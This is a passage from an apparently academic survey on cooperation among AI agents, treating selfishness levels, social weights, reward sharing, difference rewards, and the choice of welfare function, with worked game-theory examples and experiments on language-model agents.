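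Other arrangements don't fit the one-to-one pattern of principals and agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) considers a supervising agent that delegates parts of a task to several specialised agents and combines their answers. The supervisor is the only principal, and the specialists have private information that is hard for it to observe. In a delegation game, by contrast, the principals have nothing to observe or decide once the game begins. Sourbut and colleagues say that future work could relax both the one-to-one pattern and the assumption that principals are passive.

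The principals' preferences may also change. Großmann points out that AI systems can influence the values by which people later judge them. If the first passenger in the route game came to enjoy the Autobahn because the car always took it, the car's IA would rise even though the car had not changed. Theorem 1 would then guarantee smaller regret under the passenger's new preferences, but it does not settle whether the old ones should still count.

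## How much weight each agent must give to the group

Two agents in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate if each maximises the principals' total payoff, but this lowers their individual alignment (IA) to 0.42. An agent can also give the group only some weight. One measure of the conflict in a game is the smallest weight at which the best outcome becomes stable.

### The selfishness level

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, by Krzysztof Apt and Guido Schäfer, adds a multiple of welfare to every player's payoff. If W(s) is the welfare of profile s, player i's new payoff is

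uᵢ(s) + α·W(s).

The selfishness level is the smallest α ≥ 0 for which some welfare optimum is a pure Nash equilibrium of the new game. If no α achieves this, the level is infinite. The added term does not change which outcomes are optimal, because it multiplies the n players' total payoff by 1 + αn in every outcome.

To calculate the level, we start from an optimum and list every change of strategy that would benefit the player making it. The appeal factor of a change is the player's gain divided by the group's loss. If α is at least as large as the appeal factor, α times the group's loss is at least as large as the player's gain, so the player has no incentive to change. The smallest α that removes the incentive for every change is therefore the optimum's largest appeal factor. If there are several optima, the level is the smallest of these α values.

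The four test games have these levels:

- In the mammoth hunt, a band that leaves the joint hunt only hurts itself, so the level is 0.
- In route choice, one car takes the Autobahn and gets 6, and the other takes the beachfront road and gets 2. The second car would gain 1 by joining the first, but the total would fall from 8 to 6. The level is 1/2.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 1, and the total falls from 4 to 3. The level is 1.
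- In matching pennies, the loser can always gain by switching, and the total stays at 0. The group loses nothing, so no α can hold the loser back, and the level is infinite.

The result for matching pennies depends on considering only pure strategies. The game's mixed equilibrium has the greatest possible welfare, so the level would be 0 if mixed equilibria counted.

### From the level to a social weight

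We can express the same result as a social weight w between 0 and 1, where the agent maximises (1 − w)·uᵢ + w·W. Dividing uᵢ + αW by 1 + α gives this form, with w = α/(1 + α). Since W includes the agent's own payoff, the agent counts its own payoff fully and everyone else's at a rate of w. With a social weight of 1/2, the agent counts another principal's gain half as much as its own principal's.

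Some researchers use average welfare, W/n, instead of total welfare. The weight that produces the same behaviour is then higher, at αn/(1 + αn). The last column of the table gives the IA of an agent with the required weight, calculated using the Euclidean norm and centring on the mean.

| Game | Selfishness level | Social weight (total welfare) | Weight on average welfare | Agent's IA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
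| Mammoth hunt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Route choice | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.85 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.77 |
| Matching pennies | infinite | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent in this prisoner's dilemma can thus support cooperation with an IA of 0.77. Other games require a much smaller reduction in IA. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where loyal agents lose 98% of the ideal range, a lone defector gains 0.01 and the group loses 0.99. A social weight of 1% is therefore enough to make cooperation stable and prevent that loss, and the agents' IA is still about 0.995.

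The selfishness level does not depend on how bad the existing equilibrium is, because it uses only the optimum and the outcomes one agent can reach by deviating from it. In the earlier version of the Traveller's Dilemma, a traveller who undercuts the highest claim by one gains 1 and reduces the pair's total by 1. The level is therefore 1 whether the highest claim is 2 or 1,000, although the equilibrium falls much further short of the optimum in the second case. (Apt and Schäfer use a version in which the bonus and the penalty are both b, which gives a level of (b − 1)/2.) *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* proves that any positive level can occur with any price of stability above 1.

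The level stays the same if we multiply all payoffs by the same positive number or add constants to them. Multiplying the players' payoffs by different numbers does change it. If player 2's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are ten times as large, the optimum is for player 2 to defect while player 1 cooperates. Player 1 could gain 1 by defecting too, but the total would fall from 30 to 11, so the level is only 1/19.

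### One equilibrium among several

The selfishness level guarantees that the optimum is an equilibrium, but other equilibria may remain. In the prisoner's dilemma with α equal to 1, each player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting whatever the other does, so all four outcomes are equilibria. Mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium once α is above 1.

In the mammoth hunt, joint gathering remains an equilibrium for every α, because the bands already agree about everything and more concern for each other has no effect. Apt and Schäfer therefore decided against requiring every equilibrium to be optimal, since that requirement would often make the level infinite.

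Route choice has a similar problem. When α is above 1/2, sharing the Autobahn is no longer an equilibrium, but the cars still have to decide which one takes the beachfront road. If they cannot, they may end up in a mixed equilibrium. In that equilibrium, even two cars that care only about the total each take the Autobahn with probability 0.8, and their expected total is 6.4 out of 8.

### Larger groups

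Suppose each of n players can give up c to give every other player a benefit b. A player who defects keeps c but lowers the group's total payoff by b(n − 1) − c, so the selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c). With b = 2 and c = 1, two players are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each needs a social weight of 1/2. With eleven players, each needs only 1/20, because each act of cooperation helps ten others.

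In a public goods game, the required social weight instead rises with the number of players. Each player decides how much to contribute, and the contributions are multiplied by k and shared equally among all n players. Withholding one unit gains the player 1 − k/n and lowers the group's total payoff by k − 1. If k is 2, the required social weight is 0 for two players, 1/3 for four and almost 1/2 for a hundred. It rises because contributors get back a smaller share of the return in a larger group, while the group's total return on each contribution stays the same.

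The level can also be infinite in games where a little concern for the group helps a great deal. In one version of the tragedy of the commons, each player takes a fraction of a resource, and each unit is worth less the more the group takes in total. If the total is t, welfare is t(1 − t), which is greatest when the players together take half. Near this point, a player who takes slightly more gains in proportion to the extra amount, while the group loses in proportion to its square. For any α, a small enough increase therefore has an appeal factor greater than α.

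The players can still come close to the optimum, though they never reach it exactly. In the best equilibrium with equal shares, ten self-interested players take 91% of the resource and attain 33% of the greatest possible welfare. With an α of 1, they take 65% and attain 92%.

### Sharing rewards

Agents can also gain an interest in one another's success by exchanging part of their rewards. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) lets each agent keep a share s of its own reward and pass the rest to the others. The self-interest level is the largest s at which all agents prefer to cooperate. It cannot be below 1/n, because at s = 1/n every agent receives an equal share of the total and already prefers to cooperate.

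In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator gets 2 by cooperating and 3s by defecting, so it prefers to cooperate when s is at most 2/3. The condition is the same if the other agent defects. At s = 2/3, the agent keeps two thirds of its own reward and receives a third of the other's. The other's payoff then counts half as much as its own, which is again a social weight of 1/2.

In large groups, the two scales can give very different impressions. In the public goods game with a hundred players and k = 2, contributing is in an agent's interest only if agents keep at most 2% of their rewards. This corresponds to a social weight of just under 1/2, meaning that each of the 99 other players counts about half as much as the agent itself. Together, the others make up 98% of what the agent cares about. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) likewise finds that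 cooperation among many participants may require them to share almost all their rewards. In other dilemmas that look similar, a suitable pattern of transfers keeps cooperation from becoming harder as the number of players grows.

Reward exchange can also partially resolve a dilemma. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* gives an example with two thresholds, k₁/n and the lower k₂/n. Agents contribute nothing when s is above both, a limited amount when s is between them, and everything when s is below both. Reporting only the threshold for full cooperation would leave out the intermediate stage.

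### Socially-Weighted Alignment

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, apply a social weight to language-model agents that share a limited resource, such as a service with a rate limit. Each of n agents chooses a demand xᵢ. The total demand is X and the capacity is C. An agent's reward is

Rᵢ = xᵢ − (β/n)·max(0, X − C),

where β, which is greater than 1, sets the severity of congestion. The agent maximises (1 − λ)·Rᵢ + λ·W/n, so λ is a weight on average welfare. Suppose the service is overloaded and an agent considers asking for one more unit:

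1. The agent gains 1 and bears β/n of the extra congestion, so its own reward changes by 1 − β/n. If β is less than n, this is positive, and self-interested agents all demand the maximum.
2. The group gains 1 and loses β, so welfare changes by 1 − β, which is negative.
3. The agent's weighted utility changes by (1 − λ)(1 − β/n) + λ(1 − β)/n.
4. Multiplying by n and rearranging shows that this is zero or negative exactly when λ ≥ (n − β)/(n − 1).

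The threshold is finite because welfare falls at a constant rate as soon as demand exceeds capacity, unlike in the tragedy of the commons. Above the threshold, the agents use exactly the full capacity in equilibrium if they can demand that much, since an agent still gains by claiming any unused part. Any division of the capacity is stable as long as no agent exceeds the limit on individual demand.

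With a β of 1.6, the threshold rises from 0.85 for five agents to 0.9994 for 1,000. Most of this increase comes from using average welfare. If agents weigh total welfare instead, the required weight is the threshold divided by β, which rises only from 0.53 to 0.62, so even in the larger group they don't have to give up nearly all concern for their own users.

Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the idea with five small language models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In each run, five agents shared a capacity of 20 for 20 steps. The language model proposed candidate demands, and a formula scored each one for the agent and for the group. The agent took the candidate with the highest weighted score. It predicted the others' demand from a moving average of past demand.

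With β at 1.6, the service was overloaded most of the time at low values of λ, and overload fell sharply as λ approached 0.85. Overload fell gradually with some models, but with others it stayed near its maximum until λ was close to the threshold. Mumcu and Yilmaz also tested one model, Phi-3.5-mini, with β at 3, which lowers the predicted threshold to 0.5. In that test, the service was persistently overloaded when λ was below 0.5 and consistently stable at 0.5 and above.

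These results are weak evidence of how language models weigh a group's interests, because the formula determined the choice. The formula also differs from the theory. It measures the agent's benefit as its demand divided by the largest allowed demand, without subtracting the agent's share of the congestion, and it divides the group's predicted welfare by a fixed reference value. Its threshold depends on those two constants and not on the number of agents. For example, if the reference value is 20 and the largest demand is 10, the thresholds are 0.77 and 0.5 for the two values of β. With a largest demand of 5, they are 0.87 and 0.67. The experiments tested λ in steps of 0.1 and never varied the number of agents, so they are stronger evidence for the predicted effect of β than for the theory's exact formula.

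### When more concern makes things worse

Concern for the group can stabilise bad outcomes as well as good ones. The selfishness level does not capture this harm, because it depends only on when an optimum becomes stable, and an optimum that is stable at one α stays stable at every higher α.

Suppose two players each choose between a cheap facility that costs 1 and an expensive one that costs 3. Players who choose the same facility split its cost. A self-interested player does better with the cheap facility whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to share it, at a total cost of 1.

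Suppose both players are at the expensive facility, paying 1.5 each. A player who moved alone to the cheap facility would pay 1, but the total would rise from 3 to 4 because the pair would be paying for both facilities. With a social weight of w, the player compares a weighted cost of 1.5(1 − w) + 3w for staying with (1 − w) + 4w for leaving. Staying is at least as good once w reaches 1/3, so sharing the expensive facility becomes an equilibrium and the price of anarchy rises from 1 to 3. The selfishness level does not reflect this change. It is 0 because sharing the cheap facility is an equilibrium for every w.

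*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) studies this effect in several classes of games. The paper's general explanation is that a change of strategy may affect many players, so altruistic players are more reluctant to make one. This makes more outcomes stable, and the worst stable outcome can be worse than before. The table shows the highest possible price of anarchy when all players have the same social weight.

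| Class of games | Weight 0 | Weight 1/2 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion games | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Cost sharing, two players | 2 | 4 | unbounded |
| Utility games, such as some covering problems | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear congestion, one road each from the same set (pure equilibria) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

The first row follows the formula (5 + 4w)/(2 + w), which Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues had proved for pure equilibria. The earlier network with three drivers and six roads shows how altruism can fail to help. When all three take their long routes, each loses 5 minutes. A driver who switches alone still loses 5 minutes but raises the total from 15 to 16, so an altruistic driver has a reason to stay on the long route where a selfish one would be indifferent.

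A small change makes altruistic drivers strictly worse off in this respect. If each user of an A road adds 1.5 minutes to every user's trip there instead of 1, a selfish driver would leave the long route, cutting its own time from 7 minutes to 6.5. But the drivers' total time would rise from 21 minutes to 21.5, so drivers with a social weight of at least 1/2 stay, which keeps the total at 2.8 times the optimum of 7.5.

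The best equilibrium tends to improve with altruism. Chen and colleagues show that the price of stability in linear congestion games is at most 2/(1 + w), which falls to 1 at full altruism. Group-minded agents therefore face little risk if they can agree on an equilibrium, but those that can't may get stuck in a worse one than selfish agents would accept.

The last row of the table is an exception to the results on worst equilibria. When each player picks a single road from the same set, altruism improves the worst pure equilibria. If players randomise, the total cost can still be almost twice the optimum at any social weight.

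A group in which only some agents are altruistic can also do worse than one in which all are selfish. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) shows this for congestion in continuous traffic, where some of the traffic is completely altruistic, such as benevolent self-driving cars, and the rest is selfish. For the class of networks studied, the worst-case harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and it vanishes as the altruistic share approaches 0 or 1. Introducing group-minded agents one at a time could therefore worsen outcomes before improving them. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) looks for conditions under which altruists are guaranteed to reduce congestion in such networks.

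### Agents that misjudge the group's welfare

An agent with a social weight of 1 still needs a way to estimate the group's welfare. Mumcu and Yilmaz acknowledge that a noisy or delayed estimate could weaken the effect of their method. *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium* (Konda, Chandan and Marden, 2024) gives guarantees for agents whose utilities differ from welfare by a limited amount.

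One of their examples is a team of robots that monitors wildlife. Every robot's goal is for the team to cover the most valuable areas, but each has its own estimate of each area's value. If the robots take turns choosing best responses, they may never settle on one outcome, because a change that improves coverage by one robot's estimates can worsen it by another's. The process eventually enters a set of outcomes that it cannot leave, and a sink equilibrium describes how often each outcome in that set occurs in the long run. In matching pennies, for example, the players cycle through all four outcomes.

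There are two ways to limit the deviation. A game is arithmetically misaligned by δ if every agent's utility is within a fraction δ of welfare at every outcome:

|Uᵢ(s) − W(s)| ≤ δ·W(s).

Geometric misalignment by δ means that the ratio Uᵢ(s)/W(s) always lies between 1 − δ and 1/(1 − δ). Welfare must not be negative in either case, and the guarantees assume that best responses are unique.

In a covering problem, agents with no misalignment are sure of at least half the best coverage. For geometric misalignment, the argument goes as follows:

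1. In the long run, average welfare is steady. If we pick an agent at random and let it make a best response, expected welfare stays the same.
2. By its own estimate, an agent's best response is at least as good as switching to its part of the optimum. Converting from welfare to the estimate and back costs a factor of 1 − δ each time, so true welfare after the best response is at least (1 − δ)² times what it would be after the switch.
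3. In a covering problem, if each agent's switch is considered separately, the resulting changes in welfare add up to at least W* − 2W(s), where W* is the greatest possible welfare.
4. Combining these facts for n agents shows that average welfare is at least a share (1 − δ)² / [2(1 − δ)² + (1 − (1 − δ)²)·n] of W*.

The printed theorem omits the factor (1 − δ)² from the numerator, although the proof requires it. Without it, the theorem would guarantee a positive share of W* even when δ is 1, a value that allows agents to prefer the worst outcomes.

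With ten agents and a δ of 1%, the guarantee is 45% of the best coverage. Raising δ to 10% lowers it to 23%, while keeping δ at 1% but having a hundred agents lowers it to 25%. For arithmetic misalignment, the guarantee is (1 − 4δn)/2, which is only 30% for ten agents and a δ of 1%. But a game that is arithmetically misaligned by some δ below 1 is also geometrically misaligned by the same δ, so the better guarantee still applies. Konda and colleagues consider their bounds conservative because they assume the worst possible deviation at every outcome.

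Both definitions compare payoff numbers rather than preferences. In the mammoth hunt, each band's payoff is always half the total, so the game has a geometric misalignment of 1/2 even though the bands agree about everything. Doubling the payoffs that the bands act on would reduce the misalignment to 0 without changing their behavior.

### Factoredness and difference rewards

An older condition avoids this problem because it depends only on the direction of changes. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied how to design rewards for large collectives of learning agents. They called an agent's reward factored if every change the agent can make alone raises its reward exactly when it raises the group's objective, here welfare.

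Payoffs are factored in the mammoth hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma, route choice or matching pennies. In the prisoner's dilemma, every change by one player moves its payoff and welfare in opposite directions. In route choice, taking the Autobahn is always better for the car itself, but it raises welfare if the other car is on the beachfront road and lowers welfare if the other car is also on the Autobahn. In matching pennies, each change affects the player's payoff and leaves welfare at 0.

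A difference reward is factored in every game. It compares actual welfare with what welfare would have been if agent i had used some fixed default strategy dᵢ and the others had acted as they did:

Dᵢ(s) = W(s) − W(dᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

The agent's own choice does not affect the second term, so Dᵢ and W always rise and fall together when that agent changes its strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, with defection as the default, the difference reward is 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, whatever the other player does. These values are far from welfare, which is between 2 and 4, so the bounds for misaligned utilities would be useless. Yet the difference reward leads to the same best responses as welfare.

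The difference reward is often easier to learn from than total welfare. In the congestion game of Mumcu and Yilmaz, welfare depends on all the agents' demands, so one agent among a thousand would hardly notice the effect of its own choice. If the default is to demand nothing, and the service would be overloaded even without the agent, its difference reward is (1 − β)xᵢ, which depends only on its own demand. But the designer must be able to work out what would have happened under the default.

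Difference rewards also do not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. If two bands are gathering and gathering is the default, a band that switches to hunting alone receives 2 − 4 = −2, while one that keeps gathering receives 0.

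## Which welfare function, and whose welfare

A designer needs a welfare function before calculating a difference reward, welfare regret, collective alignment or the selfishness level. So far that function has always been the sum of the players' utilities. Choosing another function, or counting the welfare of different people, can move a group's score from one end of the scale to the other.

### The argument for a weighted sum

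At the start of *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi granted that the simple idea of welfare as a sum of comparable utilities had not withstood criticism from the school of the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Abram Bergson had therefore recommended a welfare function of any form, which each person would choose according to their own values. Harsanyi's theorem narrows the choice to weighted sums for anyone who accepts three premises. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state them in terms of prospects, which are gambles over outcomes:

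- What is good for each person follows expected utility theory.
- What is good overall follows expected utility theory too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is the "ex-ante Pareto" principle.)

Their proof divides fruit between two people, Ann and Bob. Each person's favourite fruit has a utility of 1 for that person, and the least favourite has a utility of 0. Overall value is 1 if both get their favourites and 0 if both get their least favourites. Suppose Ann gets a fruit worth a to her and Bob gets one worth s to him. The overall value x of this outcome follows in four steps:

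1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann and Bob these two fruits, and tails gives both their least favourites. In the second, heads gives only Ann her fruit and tails gives only Bob his, while the other gets a least favourite. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so by ex-ante Pareto the tosses are equally good.
2. For Ann, her fruit is as good as a gamble that gives her favourite with probability a and her least favourite otherwise. Swapping one for the other doesn't affect Bob, so it leaves overall value unchanged. If w is the overall value when only Ann gets her favourite, the outcome in which only Ann gets her fruit is worth a·w.
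3. By the same reasoning, the outcome in which only Bob gets his fruit is worth s·v, where v is the overall value when only Bob gets his favourite.
4. The first toss has an expected value of x/2 and the second of (a·w + s·v)/2. Since they are equally good, x = a·w + s·v.

The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. The route choice payoffs violate this assumption because the two cars cannot both get 6. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider the assumption harmless because ethics can also deal with imaginary situations. They add that Harsanyi's original theorem holds without it, although the weights may then not be unique.

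Route choice also illustrates objections to the premises. The sum is 8 whichever car gets the Autobahn, and by the second premise, tossing a coin for it is just as good as giving it to the first car. Many people would call the coin toss fairer. Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection in 1967, and accepting it means rejecting the second premise. Other critics accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but not for gambles. Each car does better on average with the coin toss (4) than with sharing the Autobahn (3), but the toss always leaves one of them with 2. Someone who cares about equality in the final result might prefer 3 each.

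Expected utility theory also requires that people can compare any two prospects. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) relaxes this requirement by giving each person a set of utility functions instead of one. It extends the Pareto principle to cases where some people reserve judgement, and again arrives at weighted sums, one for each combination of the individuals' utility functions.

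### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the proof, w and v depend on how much it matters that Ann rather than Bob gets a favourite fruit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that impartiality would determine this if we could compare levels of well-being. If two outcomes are equally good whenever they differ only in who has which level of well-being, we can measure everyone's utility on the same scale and add the utilities without further weights.

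Whether such comparisons make sense is an old dispute. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that nobody can observe another person's satisfaction and measure it against their own. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that people make these comparisons all the time, for instance when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. In his account, psychological laws determine a person's utility from their circumstances and traits. We know these laws poorly and often make mistakes, but our comparisons are still meaningful. He concedes that we may be unable to judge some cases, such as how much other people enjoy an obscure form of abstract art. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment reprinted in a 1997 collection, Robbins calls the practical implications of this famous dispute "very slender".

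The zero-one rule makes payoffs comparable mechanically, by rescaling everyone's to run from 0 to 1. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that this is the only way to compare preferences, and that it is unfair. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, rejects his argument that it is the only way.

Even if utilities share a common scale, their sum might not measure total well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) recount that Amartya Sen dismissed Harsanyi's theorems as hardly relevant to social ethics. The utilities in the theorems represent how good gambles are for people, and they need not be proportional to well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of 4.47, while a pair with 10 and 0 has only 3.16, although total well-being is the same. Adding utilities would then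 favour the worse off, as the view called prioritarianism recommends. Payoff tables in game theory contain the same kind of utilities as the theorems, so a welfare of 8 in route choice does not necessarily measure well-being.

### Sum, product and worst-off player

The main alternatives to the sum are the product of the players' gains over a baseline, as in the Nash bargaining solution, and the payoff of the worst-off player. The table applies all three measures to the cars in route choice, with a baseline of zero and expected payoffs for the coin toss.

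| Result | Payoffs | Sum | Product | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the Autobahn (equilibrium) | 3, 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| One on each road | 6, 2 or 2, 6 | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Both on the beachfront road | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss for the Autobahn | 4, 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

If the cars have no coin, the equilibrium reaches three quarters of the best possible sum and product, and it is optimal by the worst-off rule. With a coin, it still reaches three quarters of the best sum, but only 56% of the best product and three quarters of the best worst-off payoff. A group can therefore lose a perfect score when a better option becomes available, even if its behaviour stays the same.

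This depends on applying the welfare function to expected payoffs, as *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) does. Sourbut and colleagues instead define the welfare of a gamble as the average welfare of its possible outcomes. The sum is the same under both methods. But under Sourbut and colleagues' method, the coin toss has a product of 12 and a worst-off payoff of 2, so the worst-off rule again ranks the equilibrium higher. Choosing between the methods means deciding whether equality matters before or after the toss, which is the dispute discussed earlier.

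The functions also need different information. Harsanyi points out that the sum requires comparable differences in utility, but not comparable levels. Adding 2 to all of the first car's payoffs raises every sum by 2 and leaves their order unchanged. But it changes the worst-off rule's choice from the shared Autobahn to the outcome where the first car takes the beachfront road, where the payoffs are now 4 and 6.

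The worst-off rule does not avoid the problem of comparison, however. If two levels on one person's utility scale match two levels on another's, we can convert any number between the scales, just as the freezing and boiling points of water let us convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Harsanyi concludes that anyone who compares levels of utilities like those in our games must also accept comparisons of differences.

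The product doesn't require a common unit, but it does require a baseline, which need not be zero. Each car can guarantee itself 3 by always taking the Autobahn. With 3 as the baseline, each car gains 0 in equilibrium and 1 from the coin toss, so the equilibrium's score falls from 56% to 0%.

A further option, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives players gains in proportion to the most each could gain. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) compares it with the other three because what counts as fair depends on the context. Stastny and colleagues list the properties of all four:

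| Rule | Independent of each player's units | Unaffected by options nobody chooses | Improving an option never hurts anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | No | Yes | No |
| Product of gains | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worst-off player's gain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Yes |

In many games the choice of welfare function doesn't matter. Both passengers in the route game prefer the same outcome, with payoffs of 4 and 6, and every rule in the table selects it. The rules agree in this way whenever alignment loss is zero. They also agree on mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where alignment loss is 2. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), in which two AI agents with different ethical frameworks debate how to divide resources, excludes such problems because any capable agent would find the answer whatever its ethics.

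### Falling back on Pareto improvements

Without an agreed welfare function, we can still look for changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off. We don't need a common scale for this, because we compare each player's payoff only with that player's other payoffs. By this test, the outcome is inefficient when two bands both gather in the mammoth hunt, when two players both defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and when two cars share the Autobahn although they could toss a coin. The test also doesn't require calibration, because loyal agents and their principals have the same Pareto-efficient outcomes.

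But the Pareto test leaves many outcomes unranked. Three of the four outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma are Pareto-efficient, including both in which one player exploits the other, and all four are efficient in matching pennies. The test cannot rank exploitation, with payoffs of 3 and 0, against mutual defection, with payoffs of 1 each. It also cannot determine whether a change that greatly benefits 99 people and slightly harms one is better overall. The test can show that a group has missed an improvement, but measuring the size of the loss requires a welfare function.

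### The utility of an artificial agent

It is unclear whether anything goes well or badly for a self-driving car, so its payoffs may not measure welfare. Sourbut and colleagues accept that an artificial agent may have no utility or welfare in the ordinary sense, or none that we can discover. They use "utility" to mean a description of the preferences that the agent acts on, and they see no guarantee that utilities can be compared across agents.

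Yet their measures of collective alignment and collective capability add these numbers. They address this by treating cooperation as the search for Pareto improvements and the agents' weights as a description of the compromises the agents make. The agents' total then measures how well the agents work together, and the principals' total measures how well people fare. If the agents are moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake, the analysis may also need to include their actual well-being.

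The distinction has large consequences when agents and principals disagree. In the prisoner's dilemma with hostile agents, each agent's payoff is the negative of its principal's. If all four parties count equally, the total is 0 at every outcome, so it doesn't reflect the principals' loss from mutual defection. Multiplying the agents' payoffs by 10 leaves their preferences the same but makes mutual defection the best outcome, with a total of −18, against −36 for mutual cooperation. Counting the agents therefore requires a reason to prefer one scale to the other.

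### Agents with different welfare functions

So far an observer has chosen the welfare function, but agents may also use one to decide what to do. Stastny and colleagues study what happens when agents use different ones. In one of their games, two people each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. The sum is highest when both choose Bach, and the worst-off person gets the most when both choose Stravinsky. The product of expected payoffs is highest when a fair coin toss decides which concert they both attend, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. An agent that maximises the sum will therefore choose Bach, while one that follows the worst-off rule will choose Stravinsky. Both then get nothing, which is the worst outcome under either rule, although each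 uses a defensible welfare function.

Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. Some proposals are unreasonable by any impartial standard. For instance, if two players could have 15 and 10, no impartial welfare function would choose 1 and 11. In symmetric games, a fair coin toss between the efficient outcomes satisfies all impartial welfare functions. Asymmetric games are harder, and whether a game is asymmetric can depend on the units. Under the zero-one rule, the two concerts are worth 1 and 0.5 to one person and 0.5 and 1 to the other. This makes the game symmetric, so both agents could accept a coin toss if they also agreed on the rescaling.

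The researchers tested this problem by training pairs of learning agents separately and then letting them play together. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas and a similar game with coins on a grid, the agents typically cooperated. In two asymmetric games, performance fell slightly when both had learned to maximise the same welfare function and sharply when they had learned different ones. One of these games has coins that the players can only collect together and that benefit one player more. An agent trained to favour equality sometimes takes a coin for itself to make the rewards more equal. Its partner, trained to maximise the sum of both players' rewards, can mistake this for defection and punish it.

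The experiments score each pair under more than one welfare function and keep the highest score. Under each function, the score is the share of the distance from failed cooperation to the best possible result that the pair covers. A pair therefore gets full marks for reaching the optimum of any one function. This is generous, but it still detects failures such as going to different concerts.

Agents did better when they had a set of acceptable welfare functions and picked again from the set whenever the partner seemed to be following a different function. Coordination then failed only if the two agents' sets had no function in common. But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If it accepts either the sum of payoffs or a rule that favours equality, and its partner accepts only the equality rule, they always end up using the equality rule. The experiments also assumed that agents know each other's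 payoffs, which real negotiators often have reason to hide.

Other work looks for ways to limit the damage. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers AI systems that can base their decisions on one another's inner workings. These systems could agree to change how they play in ways that leave every player at least as well off as under default play. There may be several such changes, and the players must then coordinate on one, which is a milder form of the original problem. The paper offers a partial solution. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* focuses instead on developers, who could agree on how their systems will bargain or even build a joint system.

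Developers may not know which norms their systems follow. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites evidence that fairness in bargaining between language models comes from their initial training on text rather than any explicit guarantee. It also cites an experiment in which further training to maximise reward destroyed the balance between two negotiators. Two companies could therefore deploy agents with incompatible norms that neither company chose.

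### People outside the group

Sellers who fix prices can agree on everything, cooperate perfectly and share the gains fairly, at their customers' expense. The prisoner's dilemma fits this case if cooperation means keeping the agreed high price and defection means charging a low one. Suppose a customer gains nothing at the high price, 3 if one seller undercuts the other, and 5 if both charge the low price. Low prices raise the combined payoff of the sellers and the customer because the customer buys things it would otherwise go without.

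| Prices | Sellers | Customer | Sellers' total | Total with customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 2, 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| One low | 3, 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Both low | 1, 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

If welfare counts only the sellers, fixed prices have a regret of 0 and competition has a regret of 1, normalised by the welfare range. Including the customer swaps these values. It also lowers the price of anarchy from 2 to 1, because the sellers' equilibrium is now the best outcome.

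The other welfare functions lead to the same conclusions. The product and the worst-off rule both favour high prices if we count only the sellers, and low prices if we also count the customer. Here, whom we count matters more than how we combine their payoffs. The Pareto test favours fixing prices when we count only the sellers. Once we include the customer, every outcome in the table is Pareto-efficient, so the test gives no reason for or against fixing prices.

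Concern for the group is harmful here if the group includes only the sellers. An agent that gives the sellers' total a social weight above 1/2 will keep charging the high price, although a selfish agent would undercut it. Identical interests within a group don't protect outsiders either. The two bands together get 20 from the mammoth hunt and 4 from gathering, but if the hunt reduces the mammoth's welfare by more than 16, gathering has the higher total once the mammoth is included.

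The best outcome depends on how much the customer's payoff is discounted. If one unit of it counts as much as k units of a seller's payoff, the weighted total is highest under fixed prices when k is below 1/3 and under competition when k is above 1/2. Between those values, the total is highest when exactly one seller undercuts the other.

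## Measuring group alignment in systems of language-model agents

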